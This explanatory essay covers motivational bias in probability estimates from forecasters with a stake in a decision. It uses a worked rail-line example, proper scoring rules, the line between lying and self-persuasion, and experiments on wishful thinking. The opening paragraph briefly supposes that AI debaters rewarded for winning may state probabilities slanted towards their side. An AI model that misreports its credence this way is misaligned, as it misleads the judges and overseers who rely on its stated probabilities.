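# Motivational bias in probability estimates from people and AI debaters with a stake in the decision

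## How a stake in a decision can distort a probability

A motivational bias is a distortion of a judgment caused by how desirable an event, outcome or choice is to the person judging. Decision analysts worry about it because they base recommendations on probabilities from knowledgeable people, who often care which course of action is chosen. A similar problem arises in AI debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who picks a winner. If developers reward the systems for winning, any probabilities the systems state may lean towards the side they argue.

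### Who supplies the numbers

Decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Dyer and Smith (2021), in *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis*, trace its theory to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose work between 1926 and 1944 helped establish expected utility as the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The analyst lists the options and the possible results of each, then gives every result a probability and a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be. The analyst then multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

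Experts typically estimate the probabilities of each option's outcomes, while decision makers provide the utilities, which measure how much those outcomes matter (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015, *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*). Analysts obtain the probabilities through structured elicitation, which *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* defines as "a quantitative process to capture experts' beliefs". They ask for numbers because they can't calculate with words, and *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* describes purely verbal statements of uncertainty as inadequate for policy work.

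The health care guidance also recommends choosing experts who know the subject over experts trained in probability and statistics. This is sensible, but it tends to bring in people with a stake in the decision. For example, an engineer who knows one city's railways well has probably worked for someone who builds them.

### The rail line and its threshold

Suppose a city must decide whether to build a rail line. The line is worth 100 to the city after all costs if ridership turns out high, and loses the city 50 if ridership turns out low. Not building pays 0 in either case. The units might be millions of dollars, and the city values each million equally, so expected payoff can stand in for expected utility. The example is invented, but rail suits it because researchers have documented over-optimistic demand forecasts for railways in particular, as Næss and Andersen report in *Forecasting inaccuracies*,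 though a forecast can also be wrong for innocent reasons.

Write p for the probability of high ridership. The expected payoff of building is

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

This is greater than zero, the payoff of not building, when p is greater than 1/3. The decision threshold, the probability at which the recommended option changes, is therefore 1/3.

Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors the same calculation about half a century ago. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating a patient who does not. For the rail line, B is 100 and H is 50, which again gives 1/3.

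To make a decision, someone has to weigh the probability against the harms and benefits of acting. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) use the probability p to compute (1 − p)/p, which is how many times worse a wrongful failure to act must be than a wrongful action before acting makes sense. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine and a 6 per cent chance of developing symptoms. The ratio is about 16, and they doubt that leaving her untreated could be 16 times worse than giving her antibiotics she does not need. In the city's case, the city loses 100 if it passes up a good line and 50 if it builds a bad one, a ratio of 2. With a forecast of 0.25, the ratio would have to be at least 3 to justify building, so the city should not build, but with a forecast of 0.40 it would only have to be 1.5, so the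 city should build.

### Why analysts keep probabilities and values apart

Keeping the forecast and the threshold separate lets the city revise one without changing the other. If a failed line would cost 100 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 1/2, and the same forecast of 0.40 that used to favour building now counts against it. The separation also lets the city put each question to someone with the standing to answer it. A ridership forecaster may know a lot about commuters but have no authority to decide how much public money the city should risk on the line.

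Honest probability estimates are also useful after a decision has been made. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* recommends using decision science retrospectively, to help a community trace a leader's decisions back to the values and beliefs behind them. This works only if the recorded probabilities are what somebody believed, and the same article warns that corporate interests create incentives to produce biased analyses.

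The calculation also depends on keeping probability and utility separate. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the threshold model assumes the utility of a result stays the same whatever its probability, and that breaking this assumption makes the model count something twice. In their example, which concerns blood clots, a doctor defines the disease as the very recurrence that treatment is meant to prevent, so recurrence enters the calculation once as a probability and again as a harm. An expert who is keen on the rail line can cause a similar error. The city has already entered the value of a successful line as 100, and the expert's enthusiasm then enters unnoticed through p.

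Critics have long objected that facts and values can't be cleanly split, and they have a point, since even the ridership forecaster must decide what counts as "high". Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, argue that a total split is unnecessary and that it is enough to remove blatant value statements from the statements of fact. In their view, values that all the contending groups share can stay mixed in, and so can values too subtle to affect a practical decision.

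That answers the general objection well, but it gives little protection against an expert with a stake in the decision. Not all sides share the wish to see a line built, and that wish can be strong enough to change the decision. Yet the expert's estimate contains no obvious value statement to remove, because "The probability is 0.40" looks exactly like a statement of fact.

### What the stake does

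Suppose the city's forecaster believes the probability of high ridership is 0.25 but tells the city it is 0.40. The 0.25 is the forecaster's credence, the probability a person actually holds. The 0.40 is the elicited probability, the one a person states when asked for a number to use in an analysis.

| Probability of high ridership | Expected payoff of building | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (credence) | −12.5 | Do not build |
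| 1/3 (decision threshold) | 0 | Either |
| 0.40 (elicited probability) | +10 | Build |

In the analysis, the city has an expected gain of 10. Based on what the forecaster believes, the city has taken on an expected loss of 12.5, when it could have had 0 by doing nothing.

How far the forecaster exaggerates hardly matters once the report crosses the threshold. If the forecaster's credence is 0.25, reporting 0.32 changes nothing, while reporting 0.34 or 0.90 leads to the same expected loss of 12.5 for the city. The size of the loss depends on how far the credence is from the threshold. With a credence of 0.32, exaggerating by two percentage points gets the line built, at an expected loss of only 2. An opponent of the line can also cause a loss by understating the probability. If the opponent believes it is 0.50 but reports 0.30, the city forgoes an expected gain of 25.

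A stake is anything that the person giving a probability gains or loses from the event or the decision. Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a rail line and wants to know how likely it is that the trains will be busy. Someone who owns shops along the route has a stake in the event, because busy trains bring customers. A contractor who would earn a fee for laying the track has a stake in the decision, and would be paid however many people ride. The contractor has the clearer motive to shade a forecast, because a forecast can change whether the city builds but not how many people want to ride.

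*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) formally models experts who have a stake in the decision and gives two everyday examples. A division head overstates the likely demand for a product so that the company will fund its development. A member of a hiring committee misstates the odds that a candidate will accept a competing job, to steer offers towards a favourite. Boutilier argues that decision makers often cannot ignore such experts, especially inside organisations, where the employees who know the answer are the ones the decision will affect.

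Montibeller and von Winterfeldt define a judgment as motivationally biased when it is influenced by the desirability or undesirability of events, consequences, outcomes or choices. The bias can be knowing, as in their examples of an expert who deliberately gives an optimistic forecast for a preferred option and a bidder who understates a project's costs to win the contract. It can also be unknowing, as in their example of a software developer who underestimates how long the work will take, even with no pressure from others and nothing to gain from misstating the time. The city may not be able to tell the difference. If the evidence supports 0.25 and the forecaster has sincerely come to believe 0.40 after a year on the project, the elicited probability matches the forecaster's credence and the city still builds a line it should not.

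A cognitive bias, by contrast, is a systematic gap between a person's answer and the answer a formal rule gives. It comes from faulty reasoning, regardless of what the person wants. Analysts can correct some cognitive biases by explaining the logic or splitting the question into parts, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class every motivational bias as hard to correct.

### Paying for an honest number

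Analysts who cannot see an expert's credence can at least try to give the expert an incentive to state it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this idea to meteorology, where Brier worked on scoring probability forecasts in 1950. Economists now use scoring rules to elicit beliefs.

A scoring rule sets a payment that depends on the report and on what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can never expect to earn more by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report earns less on average. The simplest example for a yes-or-no event is the quadratic rule. Let r be the report, and let x be 1 if ridership is high and 0 if it is low. The forecaster receives

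1 − (r − x)².

This is a rescaled Brier score. For two outcomes, Gneiting and Raftery's version is −2(r − x)². As MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?*, a linear function of a proper score is also proper, so the city can halve that version and add 1. The rule needs an outcome to score, so we assume that the city will learn about demand whichever way it decides. Boutilier's model makes the same simplification.

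For a forecaster with credence p and no stake, two lines of algebra show why honesty pays best:

Expected payment = p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The forecaster controls only r, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when r equals p and reduces the payment otherwise. A forecaster with a credence of 0.25 earns 0.8125 on average by reporting it honestly and 0.79 by reporting 0.40. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 0.15 gap between the report and the credence.

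Other rules that look just as fair can reward dishonest reports. Suppose the city paid r when ridership was high and 1 − r when it was low, so the payment equalled the probability the forecaster had put on the actual outcome. A forecaster with a credence of 0.25 would expect 0.625 from reporting it honestly and 0.75 from reporting zero. Gneiting and Raftery reject this linear score for forecasts of a continuous quantity because it likewise rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of whatever they think most likely.

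A proper score can also stop rewarding honesty when it is converted into money. MacKay warns that a bonus must be proportional to the score, not awarded for passing some mark or given only to the winner. The mathematics department at York runs football forecasting tournaments. If there were a single prize, MacKay says, players in second or third place near the end would state bolder probabilities than they believed, hoping for a lucky jump to the top. Leaders can be tempted to do the opposite. When MacKay was ahead with a few games left in the first tournament, he gave more cautious forecasts than the ones he had calculated, to protect his lead.

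The two-line proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the payment, and values it in proportion to its size. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) shows that the second assumption matters even when the expert has no other stake in the event. If the value of money to the expert is not proportional to the amount, a scoring rule can lead the expert to report a probability that differs from their credence, although the difference shrinks as the payments approach zero. A stake in the decision violates the first assumption. The contractor's forecaster loses an expected 0.0225 by reporting 0.40, and weighs that loss against the value of the contractor's fee.

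## Telling motivational bias from lying, caution and honest disagreement

The contractor's forecaster knows that 0.40 is the wrong number, but many experts with a stake believe the numbers they give. Other experts give high or low numbers for reasons unrelated to a stake. Analysts need to tell these cases apart because a payment that deters a liar may have no effect on a sincere expert.

### Five motivational biases

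Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list five motivational biases that matter in decision and risk analysis. The examples here apply them to the rail line.

| Bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | Liking or disliking an option or outcome colours the estimate | A planner who loves trains puts ridership high and noise complaints low |
| Confirmation | Someone who wants to confirm a belief gathers and uses evidence selectively, without noticing | An analyst who expects high ridership looks up busy lines in other cities and skips the empty ones |
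| Desirability of an event (outcome desirability bias, or wishful thinking) | Wanting an event makes it seem more likely | A shopkeeper on the route hopes for busy trains and so expects them |
| Undesirability of an event | Caution about a harm pushes the estimate towards the safe side | An engineer doubles the estimated chance of a tunnel fire |
| Desirability of an option (choice desirability bias) | The estimate moves in the direction that favours the preferred option | A contractor who wants the line built raises the ridership forecast |

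Wishful thinking and choice desirability bias can shift a probability estimate in opposite directions. A resident who dreads floods and wants the city to build a flood wall has a reason to hope floods are unlikely, but also a reason to tell the city they are likely.

The evidence for the five biases is uneven. For wishful thinking, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite experiments with games of chance, studies of expert foresight and records of project costs. For choice desirability bias, which matters most when an interested party supplies the probability, they found "only anecdotal evidence". Their example is a set of skewed risk assessments at Defra, the British environment ministry. Some of the missing evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give people a side to represent.

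Motivational biases are very hard to correct, perhaps because they don't always involve an error in logic. People who commit the conjunction fallacy judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, but few insist on it once an analyst explains the logic. An expert who wants the line built may have no such error to admit. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt trace all five biases to automatic mental associations. That explanation fits the shopkeeper better than a contractor who shades a forecast on purpose.

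### Lies and sincere distortions

Strategic misreporting means knowingly stating a probability that differs from one's credence. Self-persuasion is a shift in one's own credence towards the side one has been given to argue. Both can affect the same forecast, and the total error is the sum of two gaps:

elicited probability − probability the evidence supports

= (elicited probability − credence) + (credence − probability the evidence supports).

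Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.25, but the forecaster believes 0.32 and tells the city 0.40. Of the 0.15 error, 0.08 is misreporting and 0.07 is sincere distortion. If the city could stop all lying, it would hear 0.32, just under the threshold of 1/3, and would rightly decide not to build. But if the forecaster believed 0.36, the city would hear an honest 0.36 and build the line anyway.

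Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, make a similar distinction between deception and delusion, and recommend different remedies for each. They suggest countering deception with transparency, accountability and incentives that bring the forecaster's interests closer to the public's. For delusion, they recommend the "outside view", which means ignoring the details of the project and forecasting from the record of similar ones. They also recommend the outside view when analysts can't tell which problem they have.

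Incentives and accountability work by giving people more reason not to lie. A forecaster who sincerely believes a biased estimate of 0.40 can keep a promise to be honest and still report 0.40. A large enough payment might persuade this forecaster to check the work again, but only a forecaster who suspects a problem will know what to look for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, raise this objection to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased the criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the United States. They argue that relying on such penalties assumes auditors know how far their role has affected their judgment. Punishment is also distant and unlikely, while the auditor knows the client personally.

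Auditors may well lack that knowledge. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, propose a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A National Academies chapter on conflicts of interest in medicine describes how such conflicts can affect well-intentioned people.

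Sincere error is a wider category than motivational bias. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute much delusion to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take even though they know most similar tasks ran late. They also blame anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. A planner with no stake could make either mistake. However, the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes optimism bias as self-deception, which implies a motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), self-deception involves at least a false belief that someone seems to hold because of a motivation or emotion, and philosophers disagree about whether people do it intentionally. "Self-persuasion" is a more cautious term because it describes the shift in credence without specifying its cause.

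Flyvbjerg and colleagues look at the forecaster's incentives and chances to learn from experience for clues about which problem to expect. Weather forecasters have no reason to lie and get quick, clear feedback, so their forecasts should be close to unbiased. Entrepreneurs who own most of their company gain little from misleading themselves, so their over-optimism is probably sincere. Computer game companies release games often enough to know how long the work takes, yet they keep announcing release dates they miss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues see this as a tactic to take sales from competitors.

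*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) argues that any bias on small projects that senior managers ignore is likely to be mainly cognitive. On big, strategically important projects, it is likely to be mainly deliberate misrepresentation, which the article classes as lying by definition, probably with some cognitive bias as well. This helps an analyst decide where to look first, but it doesn't show whether a particular forecaster on a big project is lying.

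### Hard cases

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's definition of motivational bias turns on what caused a judgment, and in some cases that is hard to establish.

A safety engineer who rounds risk upward because an accident would be terrible meets the definition of motivational bias, even though the motive is good. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt include risk assessments that deliberately use conservative estimates at every step, and these compound. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 0.1, its probability is 0.001. An engineer who cautiously enters 0.2 for each failure gets 0.008, eight times as high. Labelling the figures as upper bounds would avoid misleading anyone, but the analyst would still need best estimates, because the decision threshold already accounts for how bad an accident would be.

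Bias in the statistical sense can be useful, and Hahn and Harris (2014) note that statisticians have considered when a biased estimate might be good. For example, a forecaster might pull the estimate for each new rail line towards the average for all lines. This biases the estimate for an unusual line, but it can reduce the error across all of them. The adjustment isn't a motivational bias if the forecaster would make it whichever option it favoured.

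Two experts can disagree because they have different evidence, even if neither is influenced by what they want. One might estimate a probability of 0.25 from ticket data on similar lines, while the other estimates 0.45 from a survey of local commuters. The city can ask them to exchange their evidence. If their estimates then converge, they probably disagreed because they had different information. If the estimates stay apart, one of them may be biased, but they may also honestly disagree about how far to trust surveys.

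Some experts held their views before they had a stake. An engineer who decided as a student that cities need more trains, and joined a rail company for that reason, will probably give higher forecasts than most people. The job can't have caused that belief. Twenty years of salary may have strengthened it, but a high forecast alone is not evidence of that.

An advocate who has studied only one side's arguments is the hardest to classify. Suppose a consultant spends a month preparing the case for the rail line and reads nothing against it. A credence of 0.40 may be reasonable given that reading, and someone with no stake in the line might reach the same figure from the same material. The consultant's mistake would be to forget that the material was one-sided. In *Self-Persuasion*, a study of competitive debaters, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) attribute part of the debaters'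 self-persuasion to this mistake. The debaters put more effort into arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for that imbalance.

In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) designed an experiment to test whether the wish to persuade others itself shifts people's beliefs. They paid some participants to write messages urging others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid other participants only to summarise the arguments on one side. If the summarisers' beliefs shift as far as the persuaders', one-sided material is enough to explain the shift. Rand lists the resulting 2025 article as *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. If one-sided reading is the cause, some self-persuasion falls outside the strict definition of motivational bias, although it would tilt the city's analysis just as much.

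### Why a gap between two sides does not prove bias

The engineer who joined a rail company out of conviction is a problem for researchers as well as for the city. In a hypothetical group of 100 engineering graduates, half put the probability of high ridership at 0.45 and half at 0.20. Rail companies hire 40 of the optimists and 10 of the pessimists, and the rest go to other industries. The average credence is now 0.40 inside the rail industry and 0.25 outside it, although nobody has changed their mind or lied.

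These are the same two numbers as in the earlier example, where the forecaster believed 0.25 and reported 0.40. A survey that found rail engineers giving 0.40 and other engineers giving 0.25 would fit either explanation. It wouldn't show whether the engineers' affiliation caused their beliefs or their beliefs caused their affiliation, which is the identification problem. Surveying more engineers would only measure the gap more precisely. Comparisons between economic forecasters of different political parties have the same problem, since people choose their party partly because of what they believe about the economy.

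### Designs that separate the stake from the belief

When sides are assigned at random, people's prior beliefs don't determine which side they argue. Debating competitions assign sides this way, and Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four of them. Before each debate, the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then gave probabilities for factual statements that would help one side or the other. At the start of the tournament, before they knew their sides, debaters who would later argue opposite sides had given the same answers on average, so the researchers could attribute the gap they found later to the assignment.

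A gap between the two sides' answers doesn't show which side has shifted. To find out, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the same questions of adjudicators at the online competitions, who knew the motions but had no side to argue. Even with this benchmark, random assignment only measures how being given a side affects people who did not choose it. The debaters had their sides for little more than an hour, and a career in the rail industry could have a larger effect. The design also measures an average across many people, so it can't identify which debaters are biased.

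Researchers can also vary when people learn of their stake. Schwardmann and colleagues describe a mock trial, run by Babcock and colleagues in 1995, in which some participants learned which party they would represent before reading the case materials and others learned afterwards. In a 2020 study by Gneezy and colleagues, people acting as financial advisers reviewed an investment either before or after learning that they would earn a commission for recommending it. Someone who was lying would have the same reason to exaggerate in either order. So if people who learn of their stake first give more slanted answers, the stake has probably affected how they read the evidence. Those who learn of it later may still be biased, because they have a stake by the time they answer.

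A third approach is to pay people for accuracy and keep their answers private. In their 2010 experiments, Moore and colleagues had participants act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Each agent gave a public valuation and then a private one that only the experimenter would see. The experimenters asked agents to be as impartial as they could in the private valuation and paid them an extra $3 if it fell within $3 million of the $14 million value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents, even when every agent earned a fixed fee. This gap is hard to explain as lying to please a client, because the client would never see the private valuation.

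Schwardmann and colleagues paid their debaters using a version of the quadratic rule in which a better score raises the chance of winning a prize. In theory, this version rewards honesty whatever a person's attitude to risk, which avoids the problem that Kadane and colleagues identified. Researchers still debate whether it works in practice. The incentive is also weak. Reporting a probability 10 percentage points away from one's true belief lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, an expected loss of 50 cents on a €50 prize. Some debaters might accept that loss out of loyalty to their side.

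Even so, partisan gaps in surveys shrink when researchers pay for accuracy, according to a 2015 study by Bullock and colleagues that Schwardmann and colleagues cite. Some of the gap may therefore come from people cheering for their party rather than reporting what they believe. Any gap that remains when people answer privately and are paid for accuracy is more likely to be sincere, but it could still come from one-sided reading or, where people chose their own side, from beliefs they already held.

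Researchers have to compare working experts' forecasts with outcomes to find out whether the forecasts are too high. One disappointing transit line proves little, because if the probability of high ridership is 0.40, it should fail to appear 60 per cent of the time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore list bad luck as a third explanation, alongside delusion and deception. If forecasters gave a probability of 0.40 for each of a hundred lines and only 25 were busy, luck would be a poor explanation, unless something like a recession had affected them all at once.

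A poor forecasting record doesn't show whether the forecasters lied, persuaded themselves or made an ordinary mistake. Even honest, unbiased forecasters can look over-optimistic if researchers count only the transit lines that cities built. Every forecast contains some error, and cities are more likely to build a line when its ridership forecast happens to be too high.

Comparing projects with different incentives can narrow down the cause. Flyvbjerg and colleagues contrast rail projects, which typically compete for grants, with road projects, which usually draw on a budget already set aside for roads. They report large overestimates of demand for rail and no such bias for roads, which fits the idea that competition for money encourages exaggeration. But cities build roads more often than railways, so road planners have also had more chances to learn from their mistakes.

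## Whether wanting an outcome makes it seem more likely

Wishful thinking is the simplest motivational bias. Surveys seem to support it but can't establish that people's wishes cause their predictions. In the American presidential election of 1932, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73 per cent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that voters may have come to favour whoever looked likely to win. To avoid this identification problem, researchers have to assign people a preferred outcome at random and see whether their forecasts follow it.

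### Predicting the card that pays

In the classic experiment, as Krizan and Windschitl recount, Marks showed children packs of cards in 1951 and told them what share had pictures, from one in ten to nine in ten. Drawing a picture won the child a point with some packs and lost a point with others. Before each draw, Marks asked what the child really believed would happen. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin ran the same experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller gap, with 61 per cent expecting the marked card when it won points and 48 per cent when it lost them.

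Rotter objected in 1954 that participants had no reason to separate what they expected from what they hoped, so their hopes might have changed only what they said. Later researchers paid small sums for accuracy and still found the effect. The experimenter also knew which cards paid and might have hinted at the hoped-for answer. To prevent this, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, had a computer show the values only to the participant. Fifteen students predicted draws from 30 decks of ten cards. In each deck, one type of card won the student a dollar, lost them a dollar or was worth nothing when drawn, whatever they had predicted. Every correct prediction earned 25 cents. The students predicted that type 68.7 per cent of the time when it won a dollar, 50.0 per cent when it was worth nothing and 38.0 per cent when it lost a dollar.

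The gap was widest when five of the ten cards were of the type in question. With such a deck, either prediction is equally likely to earn the 25 cents, so a student can guess hopefully without lowering the chance of winning the money. The guess is also weak evidence of what the student believes, because someone who predicts the winning card may still put its probability at one half.

### Asking for the probability instead

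In four experiments in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed participants a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked them to estimate the probability of drawing one colour at random. Participants did not give higher estimates when drawing that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

The next two experiments used short stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Making one rival more appealing did not make people think that rival was more likely to win. A slight bias appeared only when the researchers promised participants a prize if a particular rival won. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would win a prize if it did gave no higher estimates than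 those who would win if it didn't. However, the researchers also paid for accuracy, which may have hidden a bias.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that if desire has any effect, it changes which evidence comes to mind, not how people judge the evidence in front of them. Suppose a planner who hopes for busy trains sees a list of 20 comparable lines, six of them busy. If they are right, the planner will estimate a 30 per cent chance of busy trains, as anyone else would. Without the list, the planner may remember the busy lines more easily than the empty ones and say 45 per cent. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly because they varied what people wanted, not what they remembered.

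In *Predicting World Cup results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised participants money if one randomly chosen team won its next game in the football World Cup. Participants gave that team a higher probability of winning than did people whose money depended on its opponent. But in a follow-up study, the researchers merely drew attention to one team, without offering money, and people again thought it more likely to win. The researchers therefore argued that attention alone might explain the first result, without any effect of desire.

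That argument from simplicity leaves open whether desire adds to the effect of attention. The distinction matters less to a city than to a psychologist, because a shopkeeper who stands to gain from busy trains will think about them a good deal, and either the desire or the attention may raise the estimate.

### The pooled results

Krizan and Windschitl tried to combine all the experiments on the question. They included only those in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no real control over it. The second rule excludes cases like a runner who trains harder because she wants to win a race, and so has good reason to expect a better result. They found 17 reports, 15 of them published, and pooled the results separately for different kinds of question.

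| What people gave | Kind of event | Samples | Participants | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction | Game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Probability or confidence | Game of chance | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Probability | Contests and other realistic events | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that desire had no effect. At the odds ratio of 2.26, people who predicted an unwanted card half the time would predict the same card about 69 per cent of the time if they wanted it. The other measure, g, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so it would be 0 if desire had no effect. If estimates of ridership had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a g of 0.20 would be a shift of 3 points. That small shift would be enough to move a forecast from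 0.32 to 0.35 and get the rail line built.

The near-zero result in the second row is less reassuring than it looks, because someone who knows that five cards in ten are marked can simply answer "one half", whatever they hope for. Nobody can calculate the probability of high ridership that way, so the third row is closer to the city's problem, but its evidence is much shakier. The pooling method assumes that every experiment measures the same underlying effect, but these effects ranged from 1.30 to −0.21. The average also leaves out two other experiments that found no significant bias, because their reports gave too little detail to calculate an effect.

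The largest effect came from a darts game in which Price divided people into arbitrary teams. In two experiments with this game, players rated their own team's chances between 3 and 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. The negative effect came from Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, where participants earned more if their teammate won. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones. Desire alone should have raised their estimates in both, so the pattern makes more sense if they were thinking mostly about how their teammate would do and forgetting that the opponent faced the same questions.

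### Hopeful guesses

Wanting an outcome changes people's predictions much more than their probability estimates. To explain this, Windschitl and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people in the card experiments judge the odds fairly and then, when the choice feels arbitrary, guess the outcome they hope for. They tested this against the idea that desire distorts how people judge the evidence. If it did, the bias should be at least as large for trivia questions, because half-remembered facts are easier to distort than a count of cards.

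In one experiment, students answered questions such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and stood to win or lose a dollar if a particular answer was true. They chose that answer 57.9 per cent of the time when it would win them a dollar and 52.3 per cent when it would lose them one. This difference of 5.6 points was not statistically significant, while the same comparison with cards gave a difference of 26 points. The bias reappeared when the questions were nearly impossible, such as which of two unfamiliar names belonged to the inventor of the lava lamp. Students then chose the answer 48.3 per cent of the time when it would win them a dollar and 30.8 per cent when it would lose them one.

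Another experiment compared predictions with likelihood judgments for the same kind of card draw. People predicted the designated card 72.3 per cent of the time when it would win them money and 37.7 per cent of the time when it would lose them money. The average rating on a sliding likelihood scale fell only from 52.8 to 47.8. In a final experiment, students gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" for each draw, and the money affected only the hunch.

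These results fit the guessing account well, but they don't rule out an effect of desire on likelihood judgments. The experiment had 46 students, and only some of them used the sliding scale. The 5-point difference on that scale narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger study might well have confirmed it.

In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues tossed a coin to assign 269 students to one of two basketball teams and promised them a chocolate bar if their team won. They stopped the video of the game with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. Of the students asked who would win, 75.4 per cent named their own team, compared with 48.9 per cent of those asked which team was more likely to win. Logically, the two questions call for the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that people hear the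 first as an invitation to give a hunch.

In an obstacle race, the wording of the question again affected students' answers, but this time it did not remove the bias. Students chose their assigned athlete in 82.4 per cent of predictions and 67.6 per cent of likelihood judgments, whereas an unbiased group would have done so about 50 per cent of the time. The effect of wording came entirely from students assigned to the runner in second place. Of these, 82.3 per cent predicted that he would win, but only 44.2 per cent of a similar group chose him when asked who was more likely to win.

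Professionals too can predict an outcome that they have rated as unlikely. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Milkov in which many petroleum experts predicted that an exploration well would succeed after putting its chance of success below 30 per cent. An analyst who asks "Will ridership be high?" may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one who asks for a probability.

Card draws are uncertain because of chance, and trivia questions are uncertain because people lack knowledge. Most forecasts involve both kinds of uncertainty. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues combined the two by racing toy cars down a slope. Students could inspect the cars for signs of speed, and they earned points towards a snack when their own team's car won. When the cars looked evenly matched, students predicted a win for the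 yellow team 74.6 per cent of the time if yellow was their team and 43.0 per cent if it was not. When one car looked clearly faster, the gap was 8 percentage points or less.

The bias was about as large on a smooth track as on one full of random obstacles, where the slower car might win by luck. The researchers had also expected the obstacles to increase the bias. Across six studies, including a computer game with coloured grids, randomness made no consistent difference. This counts against part of the 2010 account, which held that people feel freer to guess hopefully when chance is involved. Whether the evidence was evenly balanced mattered more.

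### Fans, electric shocks and an election

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) argue in *Hope Over Experience* that laboratory prizes such as a chocolate bar may be too small for people to care much about, so they studied people who care a great deal about the outcome. They asked American football fans to predict every week's games through a 17-week season, and analysed the answers of the 386 who completed at least 14 surveys. In every week, fans predicted a win for their favourite team at least 60 per cent of the time, although those teams won half their games on average. Fans got better at telling which games their team would win, but the bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

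As with the toy cars, the bias was greatest when the teams were evenly matched. About 70 per cent of fans predicted a win when bookmakers' odds gave their team an even chance. The fans made yes-or-no predictions rather than stating probabilities, but their forecasts of the points margin were also skewed towards their team, which is harder to explain as a guess between two equally likely results.

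The fans had chosen their own teams, so this study has the same identification problem. Massey and colleagues controlled for the teams' quality, the bookmakers' forecasts and how much fans knew about each team. They also found that the same fans were more optimistic in weeks when they wanted a win more. This comparison is useful, but fans rated how much they wanted a win after making their predictions, and predicting a win may itself make people want one more.

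Massey and colleagues acknowledge that loyalty is another possible explanation. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error. With about 14 games a week, exaggerating one team's margin by 7 points cost at most about 12 cents and slightly reduced the chance of winning a $50 weekly prize. Many people would pay that to stand by their team. Massey and colleagues reply that simple loyalty would not fade when a team was almost certain to win or lose.

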